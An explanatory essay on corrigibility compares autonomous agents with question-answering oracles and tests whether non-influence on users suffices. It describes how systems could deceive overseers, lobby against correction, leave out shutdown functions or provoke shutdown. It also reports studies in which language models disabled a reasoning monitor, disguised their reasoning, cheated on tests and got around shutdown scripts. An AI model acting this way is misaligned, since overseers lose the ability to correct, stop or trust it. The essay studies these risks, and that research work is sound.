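# Corrigibility for Oracles and for Autonomous Agents: Is It Enough Not to Influence Users Through Answers?

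## Corrigibility, oracles and the question of a simpler requirement

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and does not manipulate or deceive them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion to AI safety research in *Corrigibility* (2015). They began with ordinary software, which programmers can stop and change however they like when it misbehaves. A system that matched or exceeded its makers in general intelligence might be able to prevent that.

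Most writing on corrigibility is about autonomous agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions in the world over time without a person approving each one. Such an agent could obstruct correction by, for example, disabling its shutdown code, keeping people away from the off switch, building a second system that has no switch, or persuading its programmers not to use the switch. An oracle is a system that only outputs answers to questions, so persuasion seems to be the only one of these methods available to it. Perhaps, then, an oracle is corrigible as long as it does not influence its users through its answers. If so, this single requirement would replace a long list of requirements, some of them still unsolved.

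### The four conditions

Soares and colleagues set out four conditions as a minimum, so a system could meet all four and still fall short in some other way.

1. The system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably it should assist them.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notify the programmers of the fault.
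4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even while it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agent that it builds has to be corrigible as well.

The four conditions include both prohibitions and duties. A system could comply with the ban on manipulation by doing nothing, but it would have to act to report a broken shutdown button or design a subsystem that obeys shutdown commands. Anyone who wants to reduce the four conditions to a single prohibition has to account for these duties.

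The conditions cover only programmers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes "developers or users", and calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when they intervene to correct it. It also gives a more general version, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a corrigible system helps to keep these people informed and in control. This version is hard to reconcile with the shortcut, because informing people means changing what they believe.

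The 2015 paper also lists five requirements, easily confused with the four conditions, for the goal that engineers give an agent with a shutdown button. The goal must make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, give it no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it, and lead it to build only successors that also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal task. Nayebi (2026), in a workshop paper on machine ethics, still defines corrigibility by these five requirements. They suit formal work, but they omit changes short of shutdown and the duty to report broken safety equipment. The four conditions are therefore a better test for an oracle, which is very different from the standard agent.

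Neither list is a complete theory. Soares and colleagues found no goal that satisfied all five requirements. Three years later, in a reply to Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely, and that there might not be a useful concept to define.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to resist

Suppose a system runs a warehouse with the goal of shipping as many parcels as possible. Its programmers notice that it is wearing out the staff, and they decide to give it a different goal. The system would ship fewer parcels with another goal, so if it can foresee the change, it has a reason to prevent it. This is true even if it understands that its programmers never meant to reward parcels alone, because it acts on the parcel count and not their intention. A system can have this reason without fearing death or disliking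 being controlled, as long as it has a goal, some foresight and an option that makes correction less likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system expects 100 units of value if it keeps running and none if it is shut down, and that the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3. Its expected value is 70. If it can send the programmers a reassuring but misleading report, it loses 5 units of work but cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Its expected value rises to 0.9 × 95, or 85.5, so it has an incentive to mislead them.

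One possible fix is to reward the system for shutting down. In this example, any reward above 77.5 units removes the incentive to give the misleading report. But at a reward of 150, an alarming stunt that loses 5 units and raises the chance of a press to 0.6 yields 128, against 115 for ordinary work, so the system has a reason to frighten its programmers into shutting it down. Soares and colleagues prove in general that too low a reward favours preventing the press and too high a reward favours provoking it. A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives here. Keeping that balance while the system's prospects change is much harder, and the paper ends without a working solution.

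The misleading report is only text. In the formal model, the troublesome option is any action that lowers the chance of a button press at some cost to the normal task. The paper gives deceiving the programmers and physically blocking them as examples. The argument therefore also applies to a system that can only write, provided it has a goal that its continued operation serves.

Soares and colleagues think that adding a penalty for deception would not be enough. The system would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, and the penalty would lead it to search for ways of changing their beliefs that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. They regard the search itself as the defect, even when it is likely to find nothing. They want a system with no incentive to resist, and they think it unwise to build one that has the incentive but lacks the means. Confining a system to answers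 appears to remove its means of resisting, but whether it also removes the incentive depends on what is inside the oracle.

### Oracles, and the people around them

The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its first long treatment in *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to flawed goals, and that solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected. So they examined ways of controlling a narrower kind of AI, one that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this presented considerable challenges. Bostrom returned to oracles in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws on the book to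 contrast two ways of using a powerful AI, either as an agent that interacts with the world continuously in pursuit of some long-term goal or as a pure question-answering system whose only goal is to answer correctly. The second is attractive because its designers can leave out long-term goals.

Researchers disagree about what kind of thing an oracle is. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) treats it as a potentially dangerous agent whose designers have limited it to one kind of action. According to the paper, most oracles would have a motive to gain more control over the world and would try to do so by manipulating users through the content of their answers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope to build a different kind of system, which they call a "Scientist AI". It combines a world model, which generates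 theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by estimating probabilities. They intend it to pursue no goals in the world, and part of the design is meant to stop such goals from emerging. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), makes separate cases for the accuracy and the safety of this type of predictor.

By the parcel argument, an oracle with a stake in future events has the same reason to resist correction as the warehouse system, though it has fewer ways to do so. The argument does not apply to an oracle without such a stake, which puts correction at risk only through the incidental effects of its answers. An observer may not be able to tell from the answers alone which kind of oracle produced them.

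Users also need to be distinguished from overseers. A user asks the system questions and reads its answers, while an overseer has the authority and the means to correct the system or shut it down. In a small laboratory, one researcher may be both. But when a company sells access to an oracle, most users have no power over it. A pharmacist who asks about drug interactions can stop asking, but only the company's engineers can retrain the system or take it offline. The ban on manipulation in the 2015 paper protects the programmers, who are overseers, whereas the shortcut is about users. The two groups still affect each other, since a pharmacist who has come to rely on the system may protest when the engineers propose to withdraw it.

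### The reduction as an argument

Put the definitions side by side and an argument suggests itself. Call it the reduction.

1. An oracle affects the world only through its answers.
2. To obstruct a correction is to affect the world: someone who would have pressed the button does not press it, or someone who would have found a fault overlooks it. So any obstruction by an oracle must pass through an answer.
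3. An answer has no effect until it changes what some reader believes, wants or does. So an oracle that does not influence its readers cannot obstruct correction.

The conclusion is that, for an oracle, corrigibility requires only that it not influence users through its answers.

This is best read as a question that the definitions raise, not as anyone's stated position, though parts of it appear in the literature. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) comes close to the first step when it reports the view that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. It mentions this as a reason for hope, because such a system might help researchers design safer agents, but adds the worry that the system might do harm by manipulating the user.

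The first step is true only if engineers cut the system's other connections to the world, which calling it an oracle does not do. Accordingly, the 2017 paper's security measures include preventing the system from physically manipulating anything directly. The step also overlooks readers that are not people. If a company feeds an oracle's answers straight into software that executes them, an answer can change the world without influencing any person.

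The second step treats obstruction as something the oracle brings about, but corrections can also fail because nobody supplied a piece of information. Suppose the logging system that overseers use to audit an oracle has stopped recording, and the oracle doesn't mention this in its answers. The overseers carry on as before, and the fault remains. This silence may or may not count as obstruction, but it plainly fails the third condition, which requires a repair or a report.

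That case also shows a gap between the argument's last step and its conclusion. Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that an oracle that does not influence users will not interfere. Calling the oracle corrigible also requires assuming that corrigibility is only non-interference, and the 2015 conditions require more than that.

The other question is what "not influence" can mean. If influence is any difference that an answer makes to what people believe, want or do, the third step is secure but the oracle is useless, since nobody consults a system to keep exactly the beliefs and plans they already had. A workable requirement has to permit some influence and forbid the rest. It might forbid steering, which is influence that occurs because the system or its training selected the answer for its effect on people or events. Or it might forbid manipulation, meaning illegitimate influence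 on a person, if someone can say where legitimacy ends. Under either requirement, the third step no longer follows automatically, and its defender needs a separate argument that the permitted kind of influence never keeps an overseer from correcting the system.

Armstrong's 2018 essay suggests that argument could be hard to supply. He grants that an artificial agent could plausibly learn from examples to avoid trickery, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. But suppose it could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour-long conversation. It could then get the same result without using any of those techniques, and Armstrong concludes that no list of incorrigible behaviours would be complete. The essay assumes this extraordinary power of persuasion without showing that any system will have it, but the example still counts against a requirement that forbids particular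 techniques and ignores the outcome of the conversation.

Armstrong was more hopeful about the smaller task of making a system's answers accurate and informative, which he thought might be solvable. Accuracy would rule out lies, but it would not by itself determine what an oracle says, because an open-ended question usually has many true answers. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that an oracle that takes such questions needs some way to rank the truthful answers by how informative or appropriate they are. If an overseer asks whether the system has any serious faults, one true answer could open with its excellent record and another with a fault, and the overseer might well act differently on each.

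## The corrigibility conditions compared for agents and oracles

Soares and colleagues wrote their four corrigibility conditions with autonomous agents in mind. The conditions do not all apply to oracles in the same way, and the reduction covers some of them better than others.

### Tolerating correction and shutdown

An agent can violate the first condition by refusing an instruction to stop, or by acting beforehand so that the instruction never arrives. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pictured a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard.

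Armstrong's remedy was to make the AI indifferent to whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to an agent and shutting down is worth 2. A bonus of 8, which counts only if someone presses the button, makes both outcomes worth 10, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or provoking the press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent recalculates the bonus for every action it considers, as the value it expects if nobody presses the button minus the value it expects from shutting down. If continuing comes to be worth 15, the bonus rises to 13 and the two outcomes stay equal, which they would not with a fixed bonus. The agent cannot change the bonus after the press, so its best option then is to shut down properly.

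However, the bonus also compensates the agent for making its own shutdown go badly. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for a fleet of construction machines. Suppose that writing a function to halt the machines when someone presses the button takes a little extra effort, so continuing is worth 10 with the function and 10.1 without it. Without the function, a press would leave heavy machinery running out of control, which scores −50 under the shutdown part of the agent's goal. The bonus becomes 10.1 − (−50), or 60.1, so a press is also worth 10.1. The agent therefore leaves the function out to gain 0.1, and it would do the same if the score were −5,000.

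An agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed also has no reason to spend effort keeping the button working. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* adds that an agent able to modify itself would not keep its shutdown function.

A stranger side effect is that an agent of this kind has an incentive to get its button pressed when things go badly. It acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it judges each plan only by the futures in which nobody does. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press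 the button.

Later designs do better, at least in theory. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) constructs a safety layer and proves that it satisfies all five requirements for a shutdown goal, including the one about successors. The agent even has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The proof covers a large set of model worlds, but not those containing forces strong enough to break the safety features. Holtman also mentions his later work on an agent that meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than one would like.

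Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one. For example, a simulated agent might cross a grid to reach a target. On the way, it passes over a tile that may send it a shutdown request, unless it has first made a detour to press a button that disables such requests. Suppose going straight to the target and refusing requests is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and going straight while accepting requests is worth 6, because the agent may be shut down before it arrives. Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. The new goal then rewards each route with what it would have been worth if the agent refused, even if it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.5, going straight and accepting scores 10.5, more than any alternative. The agent receives its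 reward when it chooses and does not count later rewards, so it has no incentive to protect them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026) also reports experiments on grids. On one grid, agents were supposed to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal and leave the authorised one alone. Agents trained on the transformed goal mostly did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. On another grid, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did about as well there as agents trained on the transformed goal, except that they often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went after the supervised fruit to get the update.

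Hudson then gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Models given the plain goal of passing and a way to disable the monitor disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated 92% of the time, and the monitor caught nearly all of it, so a system can accept correction without behaving well. Hudson set these goals only through the prompt, and expects training on such a goal to work more robustly but has not tried it on language models.

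*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single goal with five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that better task performance never makes up for a breach of the safety scores. The main proof concerns a one-round game in which an assistant can disable the switch and act, turn itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop it. It can also send a message. Under the right weights, every optimal assistant waits and sends only true messages. This result is not very surprising, because the top score directly rewards waiting. Training a system whose learned scores are accurate is harder, and Nayebi acknowledges that this problem remains. For games with many rounds, the paper gives an upper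 limit on the probability of a violation when the learned scores are slightly wrong.

Researchers disagree about how strongly existing systems resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, then told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in about nine runs out of ten. Telling the models to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of the three. Another team eliminated it completely in the models it tested by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad doubts that we can infer much from the test about cases where the request and the reasons for it are clear.

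He also objects that some remedies make agents less useful. One such remedy is to train agents to be neutral between short and long runs, so that they have no reason to prolong their own. Suppose a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however much useful work the extra steps would allow.

Most of this machinery is unnecessary for an oracle. The models in the shutdown test could run commands on a computer, but a system that only answers questions cannot edit or bypass a shutdown script. If it treats each question separately, it also has no run to prolong. The preference for assistance is the main part of the first condition that still applies. Suppose an overseer asks which hospital systems would fail if the oracle went offline tonight. A full and accurate answer makes the shutdown easier to carry out,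 and a vague one makes it harder, although the oracle refuses nothing in either case. An oracle ordered not to influence its readers could not give the useful answer.

### Manipulation and deception

An agent can influence the people who decide when to press the button without touching the button itself. Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people decide to end petrol production and press a button. After that, each petrol car reduces its reward by 2. If the agent does not interfere, people press the button after six time steps. But it can also divert a tenth of its capacity to lobbying for a delay, and it does so whenever lobbying has any effect. When each lobbying action delays the press by one and a half time steps, nobody presses the button during the factory's lifetime. In one set of runs, a reward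 of 2 for each electric car after the press stops the lobbying, while a reward of 2.5 makes the agent lobby for an earlier press.

Holtman suggests reading the button as a new law, in which case the lobbying would target citizens and politicians. The 2015 ban would not cover this, because it protects only programmers. The reduction does better, because some of the people who vote on a law may well be users. An oracle with the same stake as the factory agent could lobby too.

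The proposals for agents are less useful for oracles than one might hope. Nayebi's truthfulness score is +1 if every sentence the assistant sends is true and −1 otherwise. It doesn't penalize omissions, so an oracle that gave an overseer a true but selective account of its record would still score +1.

Hudson's method has a different problem. It makes resisting an update a waste of effort, but Hudson notes that it does not strictly discourage actions that prevent an update without any effort. Hudson suggests designing the update system so that disrupting it always takes at least a little effort. Engineers can do that for an agent on a grid by placing the button out of its way. But a reassuring answer takes an oracle no more effort to write than an alarming one. If the two are equally accurate, the transformed goal would seem to rank them equally, so the oracle would have no incentive to avoid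 the reassuring one, even if it keeps the overseer from acting.

So the second condition is where an oracle's corrigibility is most at risk, and the reduction is right to concentrate on it.

### Repairing and reporting faults

Agents violate the third condition mostly by neglect. For example, someone trips over the cable to the off switch and unplugs it, and the agent notices but keeps working. The indifferent agent described above would do this, because plugging the cable back in takes effort and gains it nothing.

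Nayebi's design includes a score for keeping the switch usable, but in the one-round game this score penalises any change in the probability that the switch works. Repairing a broken switch therefore lowers the score as much as breaking a working one. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the game has no repair move, but an agent meant to carry out repairs would need a different score.

Overseers may not want a system to repair its own off switch, because that would require giving it access to the switch. They may prefer that it only report the fault, which the third condition accepts as the minimum. An oracle can only report faults, which raises the question of whom to tell. Suppose a pharmacist asks whether two drugs interact, and the oracle's data show that its drug database stopped updating in March. The oracle should warn her for her patient's sake, but she can't repair the database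 and may not pass the warning on. To meet the condition, the oracle would need a way to reach its overseers, such as a field attached to each answer that only the engineers read. It would also need to judge which defects are worth reporting, because a report that listed every conceivable defect would bury the serious ones.

As in the earlier case of the broken logging system, the reduction does not include this duty. It would even count a useful fault report against the oracle, because the report changes what the engineers believe and do. The 2015 conditions include reporting faults as part of corrigibility, so a defender could reply that it is only part of being a good oracle, but would then have to reject those conditions.

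Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, ask for much more than fault reports. Building on earlier work by Harms, they propose AI models whose single overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Harms thinks of a corrigible system as a flawed tool that helps its owners find and fix its flaws. It would volunteer its uncertainties and possible defects, and ask for advice before any irreversible step. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no results, so it is unknown whether anyone can train such a model. Applied to oracles, this standard would expand a duty to report broken equipment into a duty to keep the overseers well informed about the oracle as a whole.

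### Preserving correction in whatever comes next

The fourth condition concerns successors and subsystems. An agent violates it by building something that nobody can stop, as with the construction machines. Hudson extends the recipe to this case by penalising actions that create incorrigible agents. This assumes that engineers already have a list of those actions. A general definition is beyond the paper's scope, but Hudson suggests a rough substitute for the short term, which is to count any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

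An oracle does not train networks or build machines itself, but people may ask it how to. Suppose engineers ask for the warehouse controller that ships the most parcels per hour, then load the code into the robots without reading it. If checking for a stop signal takes a few milliseconds, the best answer to their question omits the check. The robots are now hard to stop, but the oracle still counts as corrigible under the reduction because it has not changed anyone's mind.

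Even when people carry out its answers, an oracle that answers purely by accuracy differs from an agent because it gives the same answer whatever people intend to do with it. A powerful agent is dangerous largely because it chooses its outputs for their results, so if people were going to react differently, it would choose a different output to get the same result. In the warehouse example, the pressure towards an unstoppable machine came from the engineers' question, though this matters little to overseers who have to stop a runaway robot.

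Reading the code first would help, within limits. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, once modified by an attacker, will ever violate corrigibility, though checks over a limited period are feasible. Much the same should hold for a program written by an oracle, since the difficulty is predicting what arbitrary code will do.

An oracle's plan can remove human oversight even when people read every word of it. Suppose a company asks an oracle for a reorganisation plan in 400 steps and sends each step to a different contractor. Step 212 moves the server that records the oracle's activity, and step 309 cancels the contract of the firm that audits those records. Each contractor reads one sensible instruction and follows it. By the end, the overseers can no longer check the system. A ban on manipulation might well allow this plan, because nobody has deceived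 or pressured anyone.

Training data is a less obvious route. Soares and colleagues do not discuss it, but their fourth condition covers a system's successors, and a company may train its next model on the current one's answers. If those answers regularly leave out the oracle's own faults, the next model could learn to do the same, even if no person has read them. (This feedback can also lead training to favor answers for their effects, which is a separate problem.) Whether an oracle meets the fourth condition therefore depends partly on what people do with its answers, which it has little control over.

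### When an honest answer leads to a shutdown

So far, the reduction has mostly been too weak, but it can also forbid something that corrigibility requires. Suppose the overseer of a hospital's dosing oracle asks how reliable it is for children, and it correctly answers that it gets one dose in twenty wrong, so she takes it offline. The answer changed her beliefs and actions and caused a shutdown, but it was also the answer she needed.

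The older formulations are awkward here too. One of the five requirements from 2015 is that the agent's goal give it no incentive to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. The philosopher Thornley keeps this in his statement of the shutdown problem, where an agent must not try to prevent or cause the press. On a careful reading, the dosing oracle violates neither version. It gave the figure because the overseer asked and the figure was right, and it was not trying to bring anything about. The risk is that developers might enforce the rule by penalising every answer that precedes a shutdown, which could train the oracle to hide its error rate.

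Thorstad removes the ban on encouraging shutdown. He requires an agent to shut down on request, not to try to prevent requests, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. He does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This is a clear improvement for an oracle because it lets it give warnings that nobody asked for.

It also leaves room for false alarms. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. They argue that their proposal can overcome the objection that such AIs would manipulate people into shutting them down. An oracle with that goal and no other check on its answers could simply exaggerate its faults. Nayebi's truthfulness score would rule out false reasons for a shutdown but allow true ones. That seems close to right, although the oracle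 could still choose which true reasons to mention.

Potham and Harms's view conflicts with the reduction for the same reason as Christiano's version of corrigibility: an oracle can empower people only by informing them. But an oracle that chose its answers to empower its overseers would be steering them, even if its aim was good, because it would be choosing answers for their effect on people. Its overseers would have to trust its idea of what empowers them, and a mistaken idea could shape every answer, including answers about whether the idea was mistaken. An oracle that instead reported its faults because that information was true and relevant would avoid this danger, though it would probably report less.

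### Assumptions behind the reduction

For the reduction to hold, all of the following would have to be true.

1. **The system only answers.** *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) counts an oracle as agentic if it pursues a goal through steps of its own choosing, or if it has access to an environment such as files, tools or the web. Either is enough. The caller gets a response in any case, so overseers have to look at how the system works inside.
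2. **Correction does not need the system's cooperation.** Engineers can retrain it or switch it off without its help, and without relying on its answers to find out how.
3. **People read answers before acting on them.** Nobody runs code unread, and for any plan there is someone who understands the whole of it.
4. **Answers stay out of later training,** or overseers can recognise and remove whatever would make a successor harder to correct.
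5. **Someone else watches the safety equipment,** so that a fault comes to light even if the oracle never mentions it.
6. **"Users" includes everyone whose opinion can affect a correction.** That means the overseers themselves, and sometimes the voters or customers to whom they answer.
7. **"Influence" has a narrower meaning than any difference an answer makes.** It has to exclude the effect of an honest answer about the system's faults, and still include every effect that would keep an overseer from correcting it.
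8. **Corrigibility means only not getting in the way.** If it also includes helping people to find and fix the system's flaws, as Potham and Harms hold, the reduction fails even when the other seven assumptions are true.

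## Control over shutdown when the system can only talk

Engineers who can end an oracle's process without its help still have to decide when to do it, and much of what they know about the oracle may come from its own answers. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally models this kind of decision. Its running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some people enjoy the conversation, but others would be better off without it. The chatbot can shape the conversation in which a user decides whether to stop, and it might also ignore the decision, for example by opening a new chat window.

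### The chatbot model

The model has five parts, each of which can affect the ones below it.

1. **First decision (D1):** what the system does before the person decides. Here, the chatbot either manipulates the user or doesn't.
2. **Request (H):** H = 0 asks the system to shut down, and H = 1 lets it continue.
3. **Second decision (D2):** whether the system obeys.
4. **Shutdown (S):** S = 0 means that the system and any subagents have shut down.
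5. **Human utility (U):** how good the result is for the person, with 0 as a neutral level.

The second decision is separate from the shutdown because a system may try to shut down and fail, for instance if it has already built subagents that ignore commands. The model can also represent one moment in a longer exchange, in which case the first decision covers everything the system has done so far. For a chatbot, that is the whole conversation up to then.

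Carey and Everitt compare a chatbot that respects users and obeys them with one that manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask. In the simplest version, continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of users and −1 to the other half, and stopping is worth 0 to everyone. Users ask for what they want unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite.

| Policy | What the user wants | Request | Result | Utility |
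|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | To continue | Continue | Continues | 1 |
| Respect and obey | To stop | Stop | Stops | 0 |
| Manipulate and invert | To continue | Stop | Continues | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | To stop | Continue | Stops | 0 |

Both policies have an expected utility of 1/2. The manipulative chatbot gets each user to request the opposite of what they wanted, then does the opposite of what they request, so everyone ends up with what they originally wanted.

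### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

*Obedience* means that the system shuts down whenever the person asks it to. In symbols, this is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the request is set by intervention, so the condition also covers requests that nobody would make in practice. A weaker version, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, covers only the requests that people actually make.

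A person is *vigilant* if she asks for shutdown (H = 0) whenever, given what she knows, continuing would be worse, meaning that E[U | what she knows] < E[U if S = 0 | what she knows]. The system has to ensure that she is vigilant with probability 1. The word is slightly misleading, because someone who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant even if she pays no attention, and watching closely isn't enough if she draws the wrong conclusion. Better information lets her remain vigilant with fewer unnecessary shutdowns.

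*Caution* means that shutdown would leave the person no worse off, on average, than the neutral level: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant person would not ask it to stop if stopping were even worse than continuing.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee an expected utility of at least 0. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, vigilance means that the person asks for shutdown, and obedience means that the system shuts down. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The person's expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be with the system off, which caution guarantees is at least 0.

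The respectful chatbot meets all three conditions. The manipulative chatbot fails only the obedience condition, because it continues if someone forces the request to be "stop". Its users still count as vigilant because the definition of vigilance takes the chatbot's actual policy into account. Under that policy, the chatbot already stops whenever stopping would be better, so users never need to ask it to stop.

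### Shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore also define *shutdown alignment*, which requires the system to shut down whenever continuing would be worse, whatever the person has asked for. Combined with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees an expected utility of at least 0. Every shutdown-instructable system is shutdown aligned, but some shutdown-aligned systems, such as the manipulative chatbot, are not shutdown instructable.

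The weakness of shutdown alignment is that the person depends on the system's understanding of her. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a system that tries to learn its operator's preferences while acting on them. It manipulates the operator, estimates how this distorted his report, and acts on the corrected version. If the estimate is wrong, the average result is −2/3. A system that leaves the operator alone and follows his report gets 2/3, whether or not it is right about how manipulation would distort that report.

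A system that is unsure what people want usually has to listen to them. Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, such a system can be shutdown aligned only by keeping the person vigilant and obeying the requests she actually makes. They assume that the system doesn't shut down indiscriminately, that its own decision determines whether it shuts down, and that shutting it down does no harm on average. They also assume that the system can never rule out that shutdown would be better when the person asks for it or has stopped being vigilant.

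One way to test whether people are really in control is to ask what would happen if they changed their minds. Carey and Everitt take this test, called *non-obstruction*, from Alexander Turner. They imagine that a person's values change and that her requests may change as a result. A system is non-obstructive over a set of such changes if, after each one, running it is at least as good for her as shutting it down.

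Suppose the chatbot's user stops caring about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to obey. One scoring that fits the paper's results gives 1 for obedience and −1 for disobedience. The respectful chatbot scores 1, while the manipulative chatbot scores −1 because it always does the opposite of what the user asks. Forcing the manipulative chatbot to shut down would score 0, because its manipulated users ask it to stop half the time. Running it is now worse than shutting it down, so it is obstructive.

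Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive over every change that leaves a vigilant person vigilant. One direction follows the earlier proof, without its final step. They prove the other by taking a system that sometimes disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, and constructing a person who loses so much on exactly those occasions that shutdown would have been better for her. The definition is so strict because even a rare lapse would be a disaster for some possible person.

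Non-obstruction does not require caution, because it only compares the system with shutdown. If shutdown is terrible, a merely bad system passes.

### An oracle with a direct off switch

The paper does not apply its model to oracles, but the model allows for cases in which the person's command shuts the system down immediately, as when someone pulls the plug on a robot. Suppose that an oracle's overseers can end its process in this way, and that nothing else ends it. Then S = H. The first decision consists of all the answers the oracle has given so far, and it has nothing left to decide once the request arrives.

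A switch like this guarantees obedience by construction, but vigilance and caution still have to be secured. Manipulation still reverses users' requests, and the chatbot can no longer undo the reversal by disobeying. It stops for users who enjoy it, which is worth 0, and continues for those who don't, which is worth −1. The average is −1/2, compared with 1/2 without manipulation. Half of the loss comes from users who don't enjoy the chatbot but ask it to continue, which is a failure of vigilance. The other half comes from users who enjoy it but ask it to stop, and vigilance permits such unnecessary requests.

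The switch also makes shutdown alignment equivalent to vigilance. If the system stops only when the overseer stops it, then for it to stop when it should, she must ask it to stop when she should. By the theorem, an oracle with such a switch is non-obstructive over the relevant changes if and only if it ensures vigilance.

All this assumes that the switch stops everything it needs to stop. S = 0 requires subagents to stop too, but ending the oracle's process would not stop a warehouse robot that runs on code the oracle wrote. Carey and Everitt add that a system that shuts down should ideally cease to influence the world and hand control back responsibly. An oracle's answers can influence people long after it has stopped. For example, a hospital may still follow a treatment guideline that the oracle wrote last year, so the oracle's overseers would have to withdraw the guideline as well.

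Anyone applying the model to an oracle also has to decide whose request and whose utility it describes. Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a property of a system together with a particular person, so an oracle could lose it when someone else replaces an expert overseer. In the chatbot example, one person chats, decides whether to stop and bears the consequences. When a company runs an oracle, users read the answers and overseers decide whether to shut it down. If U is the company's utility, an oracle that keeps lonely people talking all night may meet all three conditions as long as the company is happy with the results. If U includes the users' welfare, the overseers are vigilant only if they switch the oracle off when it does users more harm than good. But they may struggle to find out how much harm it is doing, especially if they measure success mainly by how much people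 use it.

Proposals that focus on obedience add little here. Hudson argues that the corrigibility transformation provides obedience but does not ensure that people are well enough informed or that shutdown is harmless to the original goal. An off switch does not ensure those two conditions either.

A system with no reason to influence the shutdown decision may still affect it by manipulating its operator for other reasons. In one of Carey and Everitt's test cases, a system benefits from manipulating its operator even apart from any effect on shutdown. Utility indifference does not prevent this, and neither does causal indifference, a later refinement that makes the system prepare for a shutdown request without trying to influence it. The operator sometimes fails to request a shutdown he needs, and the average result is −1/4, worse than shutting the system down. An oracle could cause the same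 problem if flattery earned it better ratings and also happened to make its overseers complacent.

### Withheld information

An oracle can undermine vigilance by leaving something out. Suppose a pharmacy's oracle relies on a drug database that has a 20% chance of being out of date in each month. Running the oracle is worth 1 if the database is current and −10 if it is out of date, while switching the oracle off is worth 0. The oracle never mentions when the database is out of date, and the overseer has no other way to check. Given what she knows, running the oracle has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so a vigilant overseer would switch it off every month. If she takes its silence as a sign that the database is current and leaves it on, she isn't vigilant, and the oracle has failed to ensure that she is.

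If the oracle reported the problem, she could run it when its database was current and switch it off when the database was old, for an average of 0.8. Under the reduction, the oracle would not be allowed to make this report.

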